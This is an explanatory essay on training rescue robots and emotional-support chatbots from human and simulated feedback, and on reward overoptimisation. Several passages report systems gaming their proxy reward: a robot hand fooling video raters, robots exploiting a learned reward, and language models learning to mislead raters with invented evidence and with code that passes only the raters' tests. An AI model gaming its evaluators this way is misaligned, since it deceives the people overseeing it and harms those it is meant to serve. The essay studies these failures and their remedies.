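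Each of these judges has a different bias. A parent who is charmed by the robot may see a happier child, and a young child may give a high rating to please the adults. The observer usually knows which children had a robot because the robot is visible in the video. Researchers can reduce this problem by cropping out the robot and turning off the sound, but this also hides what the child was reacting to. If the judges agree despite these biases, the finding is fairly secure. If the parents report less distress and the children do not, the robot may mostly be comforting the parents.

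A hospital trial would still differ from a rescue in a collapsed building. An injection is over in minutes, adults are in the room, and the child knows roughly what will happen next. The robot in the rubble has to comfort a child who has none of these reassurances for forty minutes.

### Whose judgement could train the rescue robot

The robot's goal is to comfort the trapped child, but the child cannot supply much training data. In the experiments, simulated robots needed hundreds of comparisons to learn a backflip. A robot that kept asking "Was that better than before?" would soon annoy the child, and each question would change the feeling it was supposed to measure. Rescuers could ask the child afterwards, when there is more time, but they would get one overall judgement of forty minutes of behaviour, with little indication of which sentence helped.

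Volunteers could play the trapped person instead. Murphy described making people feel as if they are in a collapse by putting them in a dark room and covering them with a blanket. Volunteers can describe what the experience is like and repeat it. But they know they can leave, and for ethical reasons most of them would have to be adults who are only mildly frightened.

Adults watching videos are the cheapest judges, and a paediatric nurse is probably a good one. Their mistakes matter most when they depend on what the robot did. Suppose a robot tries two behaviours, each with 100 children, and that some children withdraw into a frightened silence. The numbers are invented:

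| Behaviour | Calm | Silent and frightened | Crying | Looks calm on video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays quiet | 30 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Robot talks | 60 | 5 | 35 | 65 |

An observer who cannot tell the two kinds of silence apart will judge the quiet robot more successful, by 80 to 65, even though the talking robot calmed twice as many children. Ten thousand more videos would not correct this mistake and would only increase the reward model's confidence that robots should stay quiet. Unlike careless errors, this mistake does not average out, and it can occur even when every observer agrees.

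Interviewing a modest number of the children could correct a large number of video judgements. If interviews show that only three in eight of the children who looked calm beside a quiet robot were calm, the designers can multiply the observers' figure of 80 by 3/8 to get the true figure of 30. For the talking robot, the fraction is 60/65, which corrects 65 to 60. The children would have to remember how they felt and answer honestly, though, and each correction applies only to the behaviour the designers asked about. When training produces a new behaviour, such as humming, the designers need new interviews.

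Researchers therefore need studies that collect judgements from the person affected and an onlooker at the same time. *Analyzing Human Perceptions of a MEDEVAC Robot in a Simulated Evacuation Scenario* (2024) describes a suitable setup for adults, in which volunteers worked in pairs, one playing a casualty waiting for rescue and the other a bystander in the robot's path. The robot drove an 11-metre route to fetch the casualty and take them to an ambulance point. It drove autonomously at a slow or fast speed, or under remote control, and the volunteers filled in a survey after each trial. The same setup with a nurse as the bystander would show how often the nurse and the casualty agreed, and which behaviours they disagreed about.

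What people say they want from a robot may also depend on when they are asked. A child in a classroom might choose a cheerful robot that tells jokes, but hate it when trapped under rubble. People discover some of their preferences only in the situation, as the trapped miners' request for music illustrates. Designers could still use the classroom answers as a first guess, as long as the robot can stop telling jokes when they don't work.

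### Learning a robot's signals from preferences

Researchers have begun to learn expressive robot signals from people's choices, although for calmer situations. In *The RoSiD Tool*, by Dennler, Delgado and colleagues (2024), 25 people designed signals for a small wheeled robot that helps find objects. Each person made four signals, for waiting, searching, having the object, and having found it out of reach. Each signal combined an animation, a sound and a head movement, chosen from 5,912 animations, 867 sounds and 2,125 movements.

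Nobody can look through so many options, so people could search by keyword or have the tool show them three options, from which they could choose the best or reject them all. The tool used these choices to estimate what each person liked and ordered the search results to match. It represented each option as a list of 32 numbers, with similar options having similar lists, and treated how much a person liked an option as a weighted sum of its numbers.

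The team then examined whether other people's choices could improve the first three suggestions for a newcomer. They sorted the options that earlier users had chosen into three groups and suggested one from each group, so that the suggestions were popular but different from one another. To score a set of suggestions, they compared each one with the option the newcomer finally picked and kept the best match:

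alignment = the largest value of (φ · φ*) / (|φ| |φ*|) among the three suggestions

Here φ is the list of numbers for a suggestion and φ* is the list for the final choice. The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With two numbers per option, a suggestion of (4, 3) and a final choice of (3, 4) would score (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Suggestions based on other users scored higher than random ones by 0.12 for animations, 0.14 for sounds and 0.13 for head movements.

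This would be useful for a rescue robot, which has no time to learn a child's tastes from scratch. It could start with a few greetings that suited different groups of children in rehearsals, and continue with whichever got the best response. But the score measures only how closely a suggestion resembles what somebody chose, and Dennler and colleagues had not yet compared personal signals with generic ones in a real task. Their participants were also students who could spend up to an hour on their designs, and it is easier to signal "I have your stapler" than to reassure somebody.

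### Has anyone trained a robot to do this?

Nobody appears to have trained a disaster robot to comfort children from human feedback, though separate studies have covered parts of the problem. Bethel and Murphy's robots used human-written rules to calm people in a mock disaster, the furry robot calmed adults who were not afraid, and Dennler and colleagues learned preferences for signals unrelated to fear. The robots themselves are also a limitation, since in 2022 Akgun and colleagues knew of no fully autonomous rescue robot that could work in a real, cluttered disaster site.

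For now, a person can do the comforting through the robot. The Survivor Buddy had two-way video for this reason, and in *Medical Field Exercise With a Social Telepresence Robot* (Henkel, Suarez and colleagues), medics used a social robot to reach people playing trapped victims. The victims paid attention to both the robot and the medic, and the researchers warn that a robot with its own social presence may distract from the person speaking through it. An expressive robot could therefore get in the way while the radio link is working, though it could help if the link fails.

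Such calls could also become training data. A nurse who talks to a trapped person through a robot is giving a demonstration, and can say afterwards which moments went well. From recordings of how nurses talk to frightened people, a robot could learn what to say when the link drops out. Real disasters are rare, so most of the recordings would have to come from exercises.

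## How are language models trained to comfort people?

If the radio link to the rescue robot fails, a language model could generate what the robot says. Several teams have trained language models to comfort people in text chat, mostly about everyday troubles such as family quarrels and stress at work.

In the usual training on human feedback, raters see one message and two possible replies. This works poorly for teaching comfort, because it may take several turns to see whether a reply helped, and the rater is not the person who needs comforting. Developers could ask upset people to talk to the model during training, but they would need far too many. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a model at the Chinese technology company Tencent on batches of 32 conversations for at least 350 steps, which implies more than 11,000 conversations. Before training, the model left the other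 person's mood near zero in 76 percent of test conversations, so it would be unethical to put thousands of distressed people through the process.

The people in RLVER's conversations were therefore *simulated users*, language models that each play a person and report how that person feels.

### A fictional person with a hidden wish

RLVER's simulated user comes from SAGE, a test of chatbots' social skills. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, built it at Tencent, and many of them also worked on RLVER. Training goes as follows:

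1. A language model invents a person from a few character traits, an age and three sentences the person might say. An example in the instructions is Li Jiajun, a sociable but impatient singing teacher of 28.
2. The language model invents a problem for this person and adds a hidden intention, such as wanting practical advice or wanting somebody to listen. It also writes down which kinds of reply will improve or spoil the person's mood.
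3. The simulated user opens the conversation, and the model in training replies.
4. The simulated user works through a list of questions about the reply, including whether it fits the hidden intention and how the person would feel about it. It then raises or lowers an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points.
5. The simulated user writes the person's next message in a mood that matches the score. The conversation continues for up to eight or ten turns, but ends early if the score reaches the top or the bottom.

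The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100:

*r* = *e*_final / 100

Suppose a conversation starts with a score of 50 and the replies change it by +8, −5, +10 and +7. The final score is 70, so the reward is 0.70. Reinforcement learning then makes the replies from high-scoring conversations more likely.

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model with about 7 billion parameters, on 500 invented scenarios. On 100 new ones, its average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of conversations that ended with a score of 100 rose from 2 to 42 percent, and the share that ended below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent. Much larger models of the time scored about the same, with 79.9 for a version of GPT-4o and 82.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the language model DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so only the small model had practised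 with the simulated user before the test.

### Reasoning before replying

The version that scored 79.2 wrote out its reasoning before each reply, hidden from the simulated user. A version without this step scored 61.7. With a different training algorithm, the scores were 72.0 with reasoning and 68.3 without, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

According to Wang, Ma and colleagues, models that did not reason first tended to use safe, general phrases such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". They don't report how often these phrases appeared, and another result fits this description poorly. When a language model rated the replies on five skills, the version without reasoning did best at offering concrete, personal suggestions, with 3.77 out of 5, while the version with reasoning did best at recognising deeper feelings, with 3.56. Also, only the version without reasoning had instructions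 to keep its replies brief and casual, which could themselves encourage stock phrases.

The team also built a more reserved simulated user, which revealed less about itself and responded well only to replies that met its hidden need. The best model's score fell from 79.2 with the ordinary simulated user to 59.6 with the reserved one. A model trained with the reserved user scored even lower with it, at 44.7. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives so little encouragement that the model rarely discovers what works. This matters for the rescue robot because a child who has gone quiet from fear is probably more like the reserved user.

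### What "verifiable" means here

RLVER stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". The reward is a language model's estimate of a fictional person's feelings, so no program can check whether it is correct. The team calls it verifiable because each change in the score follows from written reasoning about the person's character and goals. Anyone can read the reasoning behind a +8, but it does not establish that a real person would have felt better.

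People also play very little part in this reward. A language model specifies in advance what will please each fictional person, and a language model then assesses whether a reply has done so. RLVER therefore depends on what language models have learned about comfort from human writing. Its broad idea of emotion also includes how much the person is enjoying the conversation. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the person's hidden intention is to hear that they are not at fault. A reply that gently questioned whether they were blameless would presumably lower the score, even if the person needed to hear it.

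As evidence that the score is meaningful, Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that it has a correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how well a helper understands and respects a client, and 0.79 with ratings of how empathetic the conversations were. DeepSeek-V3 gave those ratings and also answered the questionnaire, using the inner thoughts it had written while playing the user. The correlations therefore show that the model is fairly consistent with itself, but not whether the score matches human judgments.

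The second kind of evidence comes from four human annotators, who read 100 conversation extracts and said whether the emotion score should go up or down. The simulated user agreed with each annotator 85 percent of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with one another 79 percent of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the score usually moves in a plausible direction. But the annotators had the same description of the fictional person as the simulated user, so the test shows that the model interprets a script much as people do. The test does not cover the size of each change, which also affects the reward.

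Even an accurate measure of mood may be the wrong target. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, found that a program for measuring positive feeling gave a polite "Thank you" a score of 0.758. It gave only 0.583 to a message from somebody who was resolving to change, probably because the message admitted that this would not be easy. They therefore rewarded a different quantity:

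*R* = Σ γᵏ⁻¹ *N*ₖ

Here *N*ₖ counts how often the person's *k*-th message after the reply expresses the values the reply was meant to encourage, such as benevolence or independence, and γ gives later messages less weight. In an existing collection of support conversations between people, the support seekers whose distress fell most expressed an average of 7.9 positive values in their last four messages, compared with 6.5 for the others. But this may be because people who already feel better talk more positively. Kim, Mok and colleagues also trained and tested their system with simulated users, and the two clinical psychologists who reviewed its replies were co-authors.

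### Rewarding each reply

RLVER's final score does not show which reply helped. If a conversation ends at 70, a reply that calmed the person gets the same reward as a clumsy one that nearly ended the conversation. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a reward after every reply.

A language model acting as judge keeps track of three unmet needs. The person may need somebody to understand the situation (*x*), to acknowledge their feelings (*y*) or to help them take action again (*z*). All three are zero when the person needs nothing more, so the distance still to go is:

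*φ* = √(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)

The reward for a reply is the amount by which it shortens this distance:

*rₜ* = *φₜ*₋₁ − *φₜ*

Suppose somebody feels understood but is upset and does not know what to do, so their needs are 0, 4 and 3 and the distance is 5. A kind reply that fully meets the second need reduces the needs to 0, 0 and 3 and the distance to 3, so it scores 2. If the next reply makes the person just as upset as before, it scores −2.

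MICA borrows this difference of potentials from reward shaping, so a model earns nothing overall by repeatedly upsetting and soothing someone. The total reward for a conversation still depends on how the person ends up.

Some replies help only later, such as a question that leads the person to explain what is really wrong. The fairest test would be to try several replies at the same point and follow each one to the end, but the number of conversations would grow exponentially with their length. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) do part of this for systems that help users complete tasks. They try several replies to the same message and reward those that get a better immediate reaction than the average, and they add a separate reward for completing the task.

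MICA instead runs four whole conversations from the same start and gives each reply two scores. The first compares the reply's immediate progress with that of every other reply in the four conversations. The second adds up the progress from that turn onwards and compares the total with the totals from the same turn in the other conversations. Training uses the average of the two scores.

On EMPA, a benchmark in which a model has up to 45 turns to calm a simulated user, MICA raised the score of the same 7-billion-parameter model from 15.7 to 58.2. Training on the total for each conversation, instead of rewarding individual replies, raised it only to 28.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user in the test, and a Qwen model did in training, so the model had not just adapted to one conversation partner. But its accuracy on EmoBench, a multiple-choice test of emotional understanding, rose only from 51.5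 to 54.2 percent, so most of the improvement seems to be in managing long conversations of this kind.

### A new rubric for every turn

RLVER and MICA apply the same kind of reward throughout a conversation, although people's needs may change as they talk. Someone might first want reassurance, then help making sense of what happened, and finally a plan. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, September 2026) presents CARE, a method that changes the reward at each turn.

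CARE uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria in ordinary language. Before each reply, a language model reads the conversation so far and writes a rubric with criteria for three kinds of empathy, which correspond to MICA's three needs. It also gives each kind a weight, and the weights add up to one. A second language model scores the reply on every criterion. The reward is:

*r* = Σ_d *w*_d · (1/*n*_d) · Σᵢ *s*_d,ᵢ

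For each kind of empathy *d*, *w*_d is the weight, *n*_d is the number of criteria and *s*_d,ᵢ is the score on criterion *i*. So the reward is a weighted average of the average scores for the three kinds.

Suppose somebody stuck in a lift writes that they are terrified. One reply acknowledges the fear and promises to stay. It scores 0.9 and 0.7 on the two criteria for affective empathy, which is about recognising feelings, so its average there is 0.8. Another reply explains how to call for help. The weights and scores below are invented, and the criteria stay the same to keep the example short:

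| | Affective | Cognitive | Proactive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at the start | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Promise to stay | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| How to call for help | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| Weights once the person asks what to do | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |
| Promise to stay | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| How to call for help | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

The promise gets a higher reward than the practical advice while the person is frightened, but a lower one once the person asks for advice.

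CARE uses human judgement to train the model that writes its rubrics. This model first learned the format from about 1,500 examples written by another language model. The team then collected support conversations between people and chatbots, and had three strong language models write replies to the same points in them. Three annotators compared each pair of replies, which produced 2,800 preference pairs. The rubric writer received a reward when its rubric scored the preferred reply higher. A smaller reward encouraged it to give the most weight to the kind of empathy that the preferred reply used most.

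These preferences changed the rubrics. Before this stage, the rubric writer put most weight on understanding the situation at every turn. Afterwards, it put most weight on feelings at the start, and understanding overtook them around the eighth turn. This shift reflects what people value in a supportive conversation, which the developers did not have to specify themselves.

But the rubrics predict people's choices only moderately well. In 166 new pairs, the preferred reply scored higher 59 percent of the time, tied 12 percent and scored lower 29 percent. The annotators also judged conversations they had not taken part in, and not every conversation was about distress. In one of the two published examples, the person is discussing whether to buy a video game online.

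### Three judges, three sets of scores

Huang and colleagues compared these methods by applying them to the same 7-billion-parameter model. They tested the trained models on SAGE's scenarios, with three newer language models as judges. The table shows the average emotion score, followed by the "success" rate, the share of conversations that reach a score of 100. The CARE results are for a version that replaces the reward in RLVER.

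| Training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 (3%) | 7.6 (2%) | 31.9 (0%) |
| RLVER | 46.5 (22%) | 53.1 (24%) | 65.0 (0%) |
| MICA | 79.0 (56%) | 83.5 (68%) | 82.5 (6%) |
| CARE | 91.4 (72%) | 98.9 (88%) | 96.5 (30%) |

RLVER gets its highest average score when GPT-5.5 is the judge, but no successes. This is possible because GPT-5.5 seldom uses the ends of the scale. Only 1 percent of RLVER's conversations ended below 10 with this judge, compared with about 30 percent with each of the others. A success rate of 22 percent or 0 percent therefore depends as much on how readily the judge gives full marks as on the chatbot.

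The three judges agree more closely on improvement. RLVER's average is 37, 46 or 33 points above the untrained model's, depending on the judge, and all three judges rank the four rows in the same order. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed only the model that played the user. The average score across the chatbots they tested ranged from 46.5 to 64.8, but the chatbots' rankings stayed similar, with rank correlations of at least 0.84.

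The change of judge may not be the only reason RLVER's score fell from 79.2 to 46.5. RLVER has four published trained versions, which scored from 61.7 to 79.2 in the original test, and Huang and colleagues do not say which one they tested. The newer judges may also be stricter, since the untrained model scored 13.3 in the original test but 9.1 and 7.6 with two of the new judges. A judge in this test normally plays the user as well, so a new judge can change the conversation as well as the scoring.

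Training depends on which replies score better than others, so a judge that gave every reply 20 extra points would barely affect it. This may be why Zhang, Sun and colleagues got similar final EMPA scores, between 56.8 and 59.5 from the same examiner, when they trained MICA with three different judges. It is more serious when judges disagree about which reply is better. Zhang, Ma and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o rewarded shallow reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave lower marks to comfort that did not address the causes of the problem. A model trained with GPT-4o as the user might therefore learn to give shallow reassurance.

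RLVER's results on the EMPA benchmark depend on the judge. It scored 26.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, well above the untrained model's 15.4, but 14.7 with Gemini-2.5-Pro and 19.2 with GPT-5.5, below the untrained model's 16.0 and 23.0. Training with one kind of simulated user had greatly improved RLVER's scores on that kind of test, but on EMPA, another test of emotional support, its scores improved with only one of the three judges. CARE scored higher than MICA on EMPA with all three judges, although its own score ranged from 38.4 to 95.8.

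The comparison may understate MICA's performance, because Huang and colleagues trained their own copy, which may not have been trained as well as the original. Their copy scored 28.1 on EMPA with Gemini-2.5-Pro as judge, while the original team reported 58.2 with the same judge, even though the untrained model scored about 16 in both papers.

### What people thought of the replies

Huang and colleagues also asked 15 people with backgrounds in psychology to compare replies from CARE, MICA and RLVER without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5 percent of the time, RLVER's 24.6 percent and MICA's 23.9 percent. This is the best evidence that people, and not only language models, prefer CARE's replies. The test somewhat favored CARE, because the conversations came from the same collection as the preference pairs used to train its rubric writer.

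More surprisingly, people liked replies from the other two systems, MICA and RLVER, about equally, although the simulated users had scored MICA between 18 and 33 points higher. The annotators judged one reply at a time, so they may have missed a strength that MICA shows only over a whole conversation. Or the simulated users may be rewarding something that people do not notice or value. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

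None of the papers on RLVER, MICA and CARE reports a test on distressed people. The human annotators read about other people's troubles and judged what would help. Huang and colleagues collected conversations between people and chatbots for their preference data, but those people were not talking to CARE. The researchers warn that their system is no substitute for clinical care or emergency services, and that a reward that adapts to each person could make a chatbot more persuasive as well as more supportive.

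## What goes wrong when a system is trained hard on a learned stand-in?

In 2017, OpenAI used people's comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to move in front of the object so that it appeared on video to be grasping it. OpenAI describes this as tricking the evaluators, but the policy needed no concept of deception to learn it, because raters preferred clips that looked like grasping and training made such clips more common.

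*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities: how good the behaviour is, how good people judge it to be, and the reward that stands in for their judgement during training. Training raises only the reward directly. When a robot hand was trained to grasp, people's judgement of its behaviour rose too, but the hand still could not grasp.

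For some goals, people's judgement is all that matters. A game character that only has to seem human to players succeeds if they cannot tell it from a person, even if it would look absurd from an angle no player ever sees. The raters still have to judge it under the same conditions as the players, who can step into its path as well as watch it. But if a character's job is to test a game by playing as people do, it can look convincing and still fail.

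Comfort is different because the child's feelings decide whether the robot has succeeded. Comforting the child includes seeming kind to the child, but not to a nurse who watches the video. A robot might get very high ratings by turning its camera away whenever the child cried.

### A feature that accompanies the goal

A reward model learns whatever predicts the raters' choices, which may be something that only correlates with the goal. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this with a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. In most of the recordings, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned to use the spoon's signed distance from the mouth when it should have used the actual distance. Signed distance passes zero at the mouth and keeps changing in the same direction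 behind the head, so the robot earned more reward for moving the spoon past the mouth than for feeding the person.

The team had a computer generate 52,326 comparisons for each of three tasks from a true reward, so the raters made no mistakes. The reward models predicted new comparisons very well, but the robots trained on them did badly:

| Task | Correct on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
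|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 on that reward, while the robot trained on the true reward scored only 124 despite feeding people far more reliably, so the training algorithm was not at fault. The learned reward's high test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test recordings came from the same process as the training ones. The data was also less varied than the number of comparisons suggests, since the team made them by pairing up just 324 recordings.

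If designers know which features are irrelevant, they can hide them from the reward model. This greatly improved performance on the reaching task but did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs. Adding a direct measure of whether the robot had scratched the itch sharply improved performance on the scratching task, but nobody has an equivalent measure for comfort.

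Something similar happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One cause was training for a "Nerdy" personality, another opaque objective, with a reward that unintentionally favoured creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other modes during training. OpenAI removed the reward. A single goblin in an answer can be charming, so a rater who judges one answer at a time could easily miss the problem.

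### Raters who see only part of what happens

The simulated hand fooled raters because they watched it from only one angle and could not tell whether it held the ball or had merely moved in front of it, as the blog post *When Your AIs Deceive You* points out. In the paper behind the post, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training does when raters see only part of a situation. They assume that a rater considers what might really be happening, gives each possibility a probability, and judges the behaviour by its average value across those possibilities.

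The rescue robot illustrates this, with invented numbers. Suppose a calm child is worth 10, a crying child 2 and a child silent from fear 0. Raters can hear crying but cannot tell whether a silent child is calm or afraid. A trusting rater thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a silent child is calm, and so values silence at 8. A sceptical rater puts the chance at 20 percent, and so values silence at 2.

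| What the robot does | Real value | To a trusting rater | To a sceptical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts: 70% of children become calm and silent, 30% cry | 7.6 | 6.2 | 2 |
| Startles every child into silence | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Keeps children talking when they would rather rest | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Trusting raters would train the robot to startle children. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Raters overestimate the learned policy more than they overestimate the best policy, so the learned policy looks better to them. Sceptical raters would train the robot to keep children talking, because talking shows that the children are all right. This is *overjustification*: the policy gives up real value to make raters underestimate it less.

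Lang and colleagues proved that when the policy that looks best to raters is not truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Their model assumes that a given situation always looks the same to raters and that the raters are otherwise ideal, so careless raters could add further problems.

The direct remedy is to show raters more. OpenAI fixed the problem with the robot hand by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. This works when designers know what the raters are missing and can show it to them.

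Designers can also tell the learning algorithm what raters are likely to believe. In four tests on tiny simulated tasks with artificial raters, this led to the best policy three times, while the standard method never did. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons had not contained enough information. Comparisons can also contain too little information in the silent child example. The trusting rater's choices show only that silence is worth 8 on average, which fits values of 10 for calm and 0 for fear, but also 9 and 4.

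### Behaviour that nobody has rated

Training pushes a system toward whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly, including behaviour that no rater has seen. In Tien and colleagues' reaching task, the reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that touched the target. But in the recordings, faster movement was slightly correlated with higher reward. The trained robot folded its arm and spun it very fast, and the reward model scored this higher than reaching the target. No recording had shown such fast spinning, so nothing had corrected the reward model's estimate for it.

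It may seem that random errors in the reward model could explain such results, but they explain only part of them. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality *X* plus an unrelated error *Z*, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected true quality of a reply with score *x* is then:

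*x* · Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

If quality and error vary equally, a reply that scores 4 has a true quality of only 2 on average, and one that scores 6 has a true quality of 3, so choosing higher scores still helps. Errors of this kind make the gain in quality smaller than the increase in score, but they don't make the results worse than before. Gao and colleagues think that true quality falls mainly because training moves beyond the data the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, but beyond it an answer can become too long.

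### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this fall, which they call overoptimisation. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the team used the labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold model.

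One way to optimise is *best-of-n*: the language model writes *n* replies, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The other is reinforcement learning. In both cases, the team measured how far the replies had moved from those of the starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They defined the distance *d* as the square root of the KL divergence. If the starting model's average quality is 0, these formulas fit the true quality *R*:

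- best-of-n: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how much overoptimisation then lowers it.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula becomes *R* = *d* − 0.1*d*². Quality is 1.6 at a distance of 2 and peaks at 2.5 at a distance of 5. It falls back to 1.6 at a distance of 8 and to zero at 10, where the selected replies are no better than the starting model's, and beyond 10 they are worse. The reward model's score can keep rising throughout, so it does not show when to stop optimizing.

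I chose these coefficients for easy arithmetic, and best-of-n could not reach a distance of 5 in practice. Its KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the distance is the square root of that, so a distance of 5 would require about 200 billion replies to each prompt. The largest test used 60,000 replies, which gives a distance of about 3.2. The team had chosen the formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 replies, so this test was a fair check of it.

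Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. The team warns that distances from the starting model are not comparable between methods, since reinforcement learning moves much further for the same improvement.

The gold model makes the experiment possible, but the experiment only covers what happens when a reward model differs from its judge. It leaves out cases where the judge is wrong, and Gao and colleagues give the simulated hand as an example of such a case.

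### What later work changed

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well. Correcting for reply length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

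The curves of 2022 did not show clearly how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable improvement is roughly proportional to:

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

Here *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the designers allow. They waste some of their data if *K* is smaller than ln *M* and risk overoptimisation if it is larger. The distance they should let the policy drift therefore grows only as the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles the drift that the data can support and raises the achievable improvement by about 40 percent.

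Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula over this range, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The formula fitted much better than straight-line or square-root growth. Growth in proportion to ln *M* itself fitted nearly as well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy labels, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. They selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training new policies, and left tests with human preferences to future work.

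The pattern also appears in everyday practice. Lambert describes training runs that seem to be going well because the reward keeps climbing, while scores on other tests peak and then decline. The models typically give long, confident answers that are no more helpful than before.

### Keeping training close to what raters have judged

Developers usually penalise the policy for drifting from the starting model, to keep it near behaviour that the reward model scores reliably. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty only slowed the drift. At any given distance from the starting model, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, so stopping the training early would have worked just as well. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

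Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty, for behaviour unlike the rated recordings, and it made the results worse. A neural network estimated how unusual the behaviour was, and the robot apparently learned to exploit that network too. Even when a penalty works, designers need to know how far to let the behaviour drift. Gao and colleagues could check this with their gold model, but designers of a comforting robot would have to keep checking with frightened people.

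Another remedy is to keep collecting feedback during training, which prevented the endless Pong rallies in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final quality under reinforcement learning by β*d* ln *k*. With β = 0.1, a distance of 5 and four rounds, the gain would be about 0.7. This gain is predicted, not measured, and assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

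Tien and colleagues' preliminary test of continued feedback was less encouraging. In each of 50 rounds, they collected ten new recordings, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model still predicted comparisons well, but the robot still behaved badly. Perhaps the early mistakes were hard to undo because the reward model and the policy had both first trained on the old recordings. Continued feedback would not have helped with the simulated hand either, because raters who saw the new behaviour approved of it.

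The 2017 experiments averaged the scores of a group of reward models, called an *ensemble*. Models trained on different samples of the data should mostly agree about familiar behaviour and disagree about unfamiliar behaviour, so where the models disagree, designers can reward the policy more cautiously than averaging would, for example by using the lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite later studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title includes the words "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". One likely reason ensembles don't eliminate it is that their members can share a mistake. If the spoon comes from the front in almost every recording, every member may learn the same signed distance.

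### Models that learn to convince their raters

None of these three remedies helps much if the raters are wrong. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can make such mistakes more likely. They trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

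The team then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. People approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers and 14 points more of the programs after the models were trained, but correctness barely changed. People also accepted wrong answers much more often. The rate rose from 41 to 65 percent in the version with the specially trained reward model, and by 18 points for faulty programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests.

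The cause is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original study's code never gave the reward models the stories, and gave the language model versions cut so short that about 87 percent of the questions were impossible to answer. Training could therefore reward answers only for being persuasive. When the critics supplied the full stories and switched to a newer language model, its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training.

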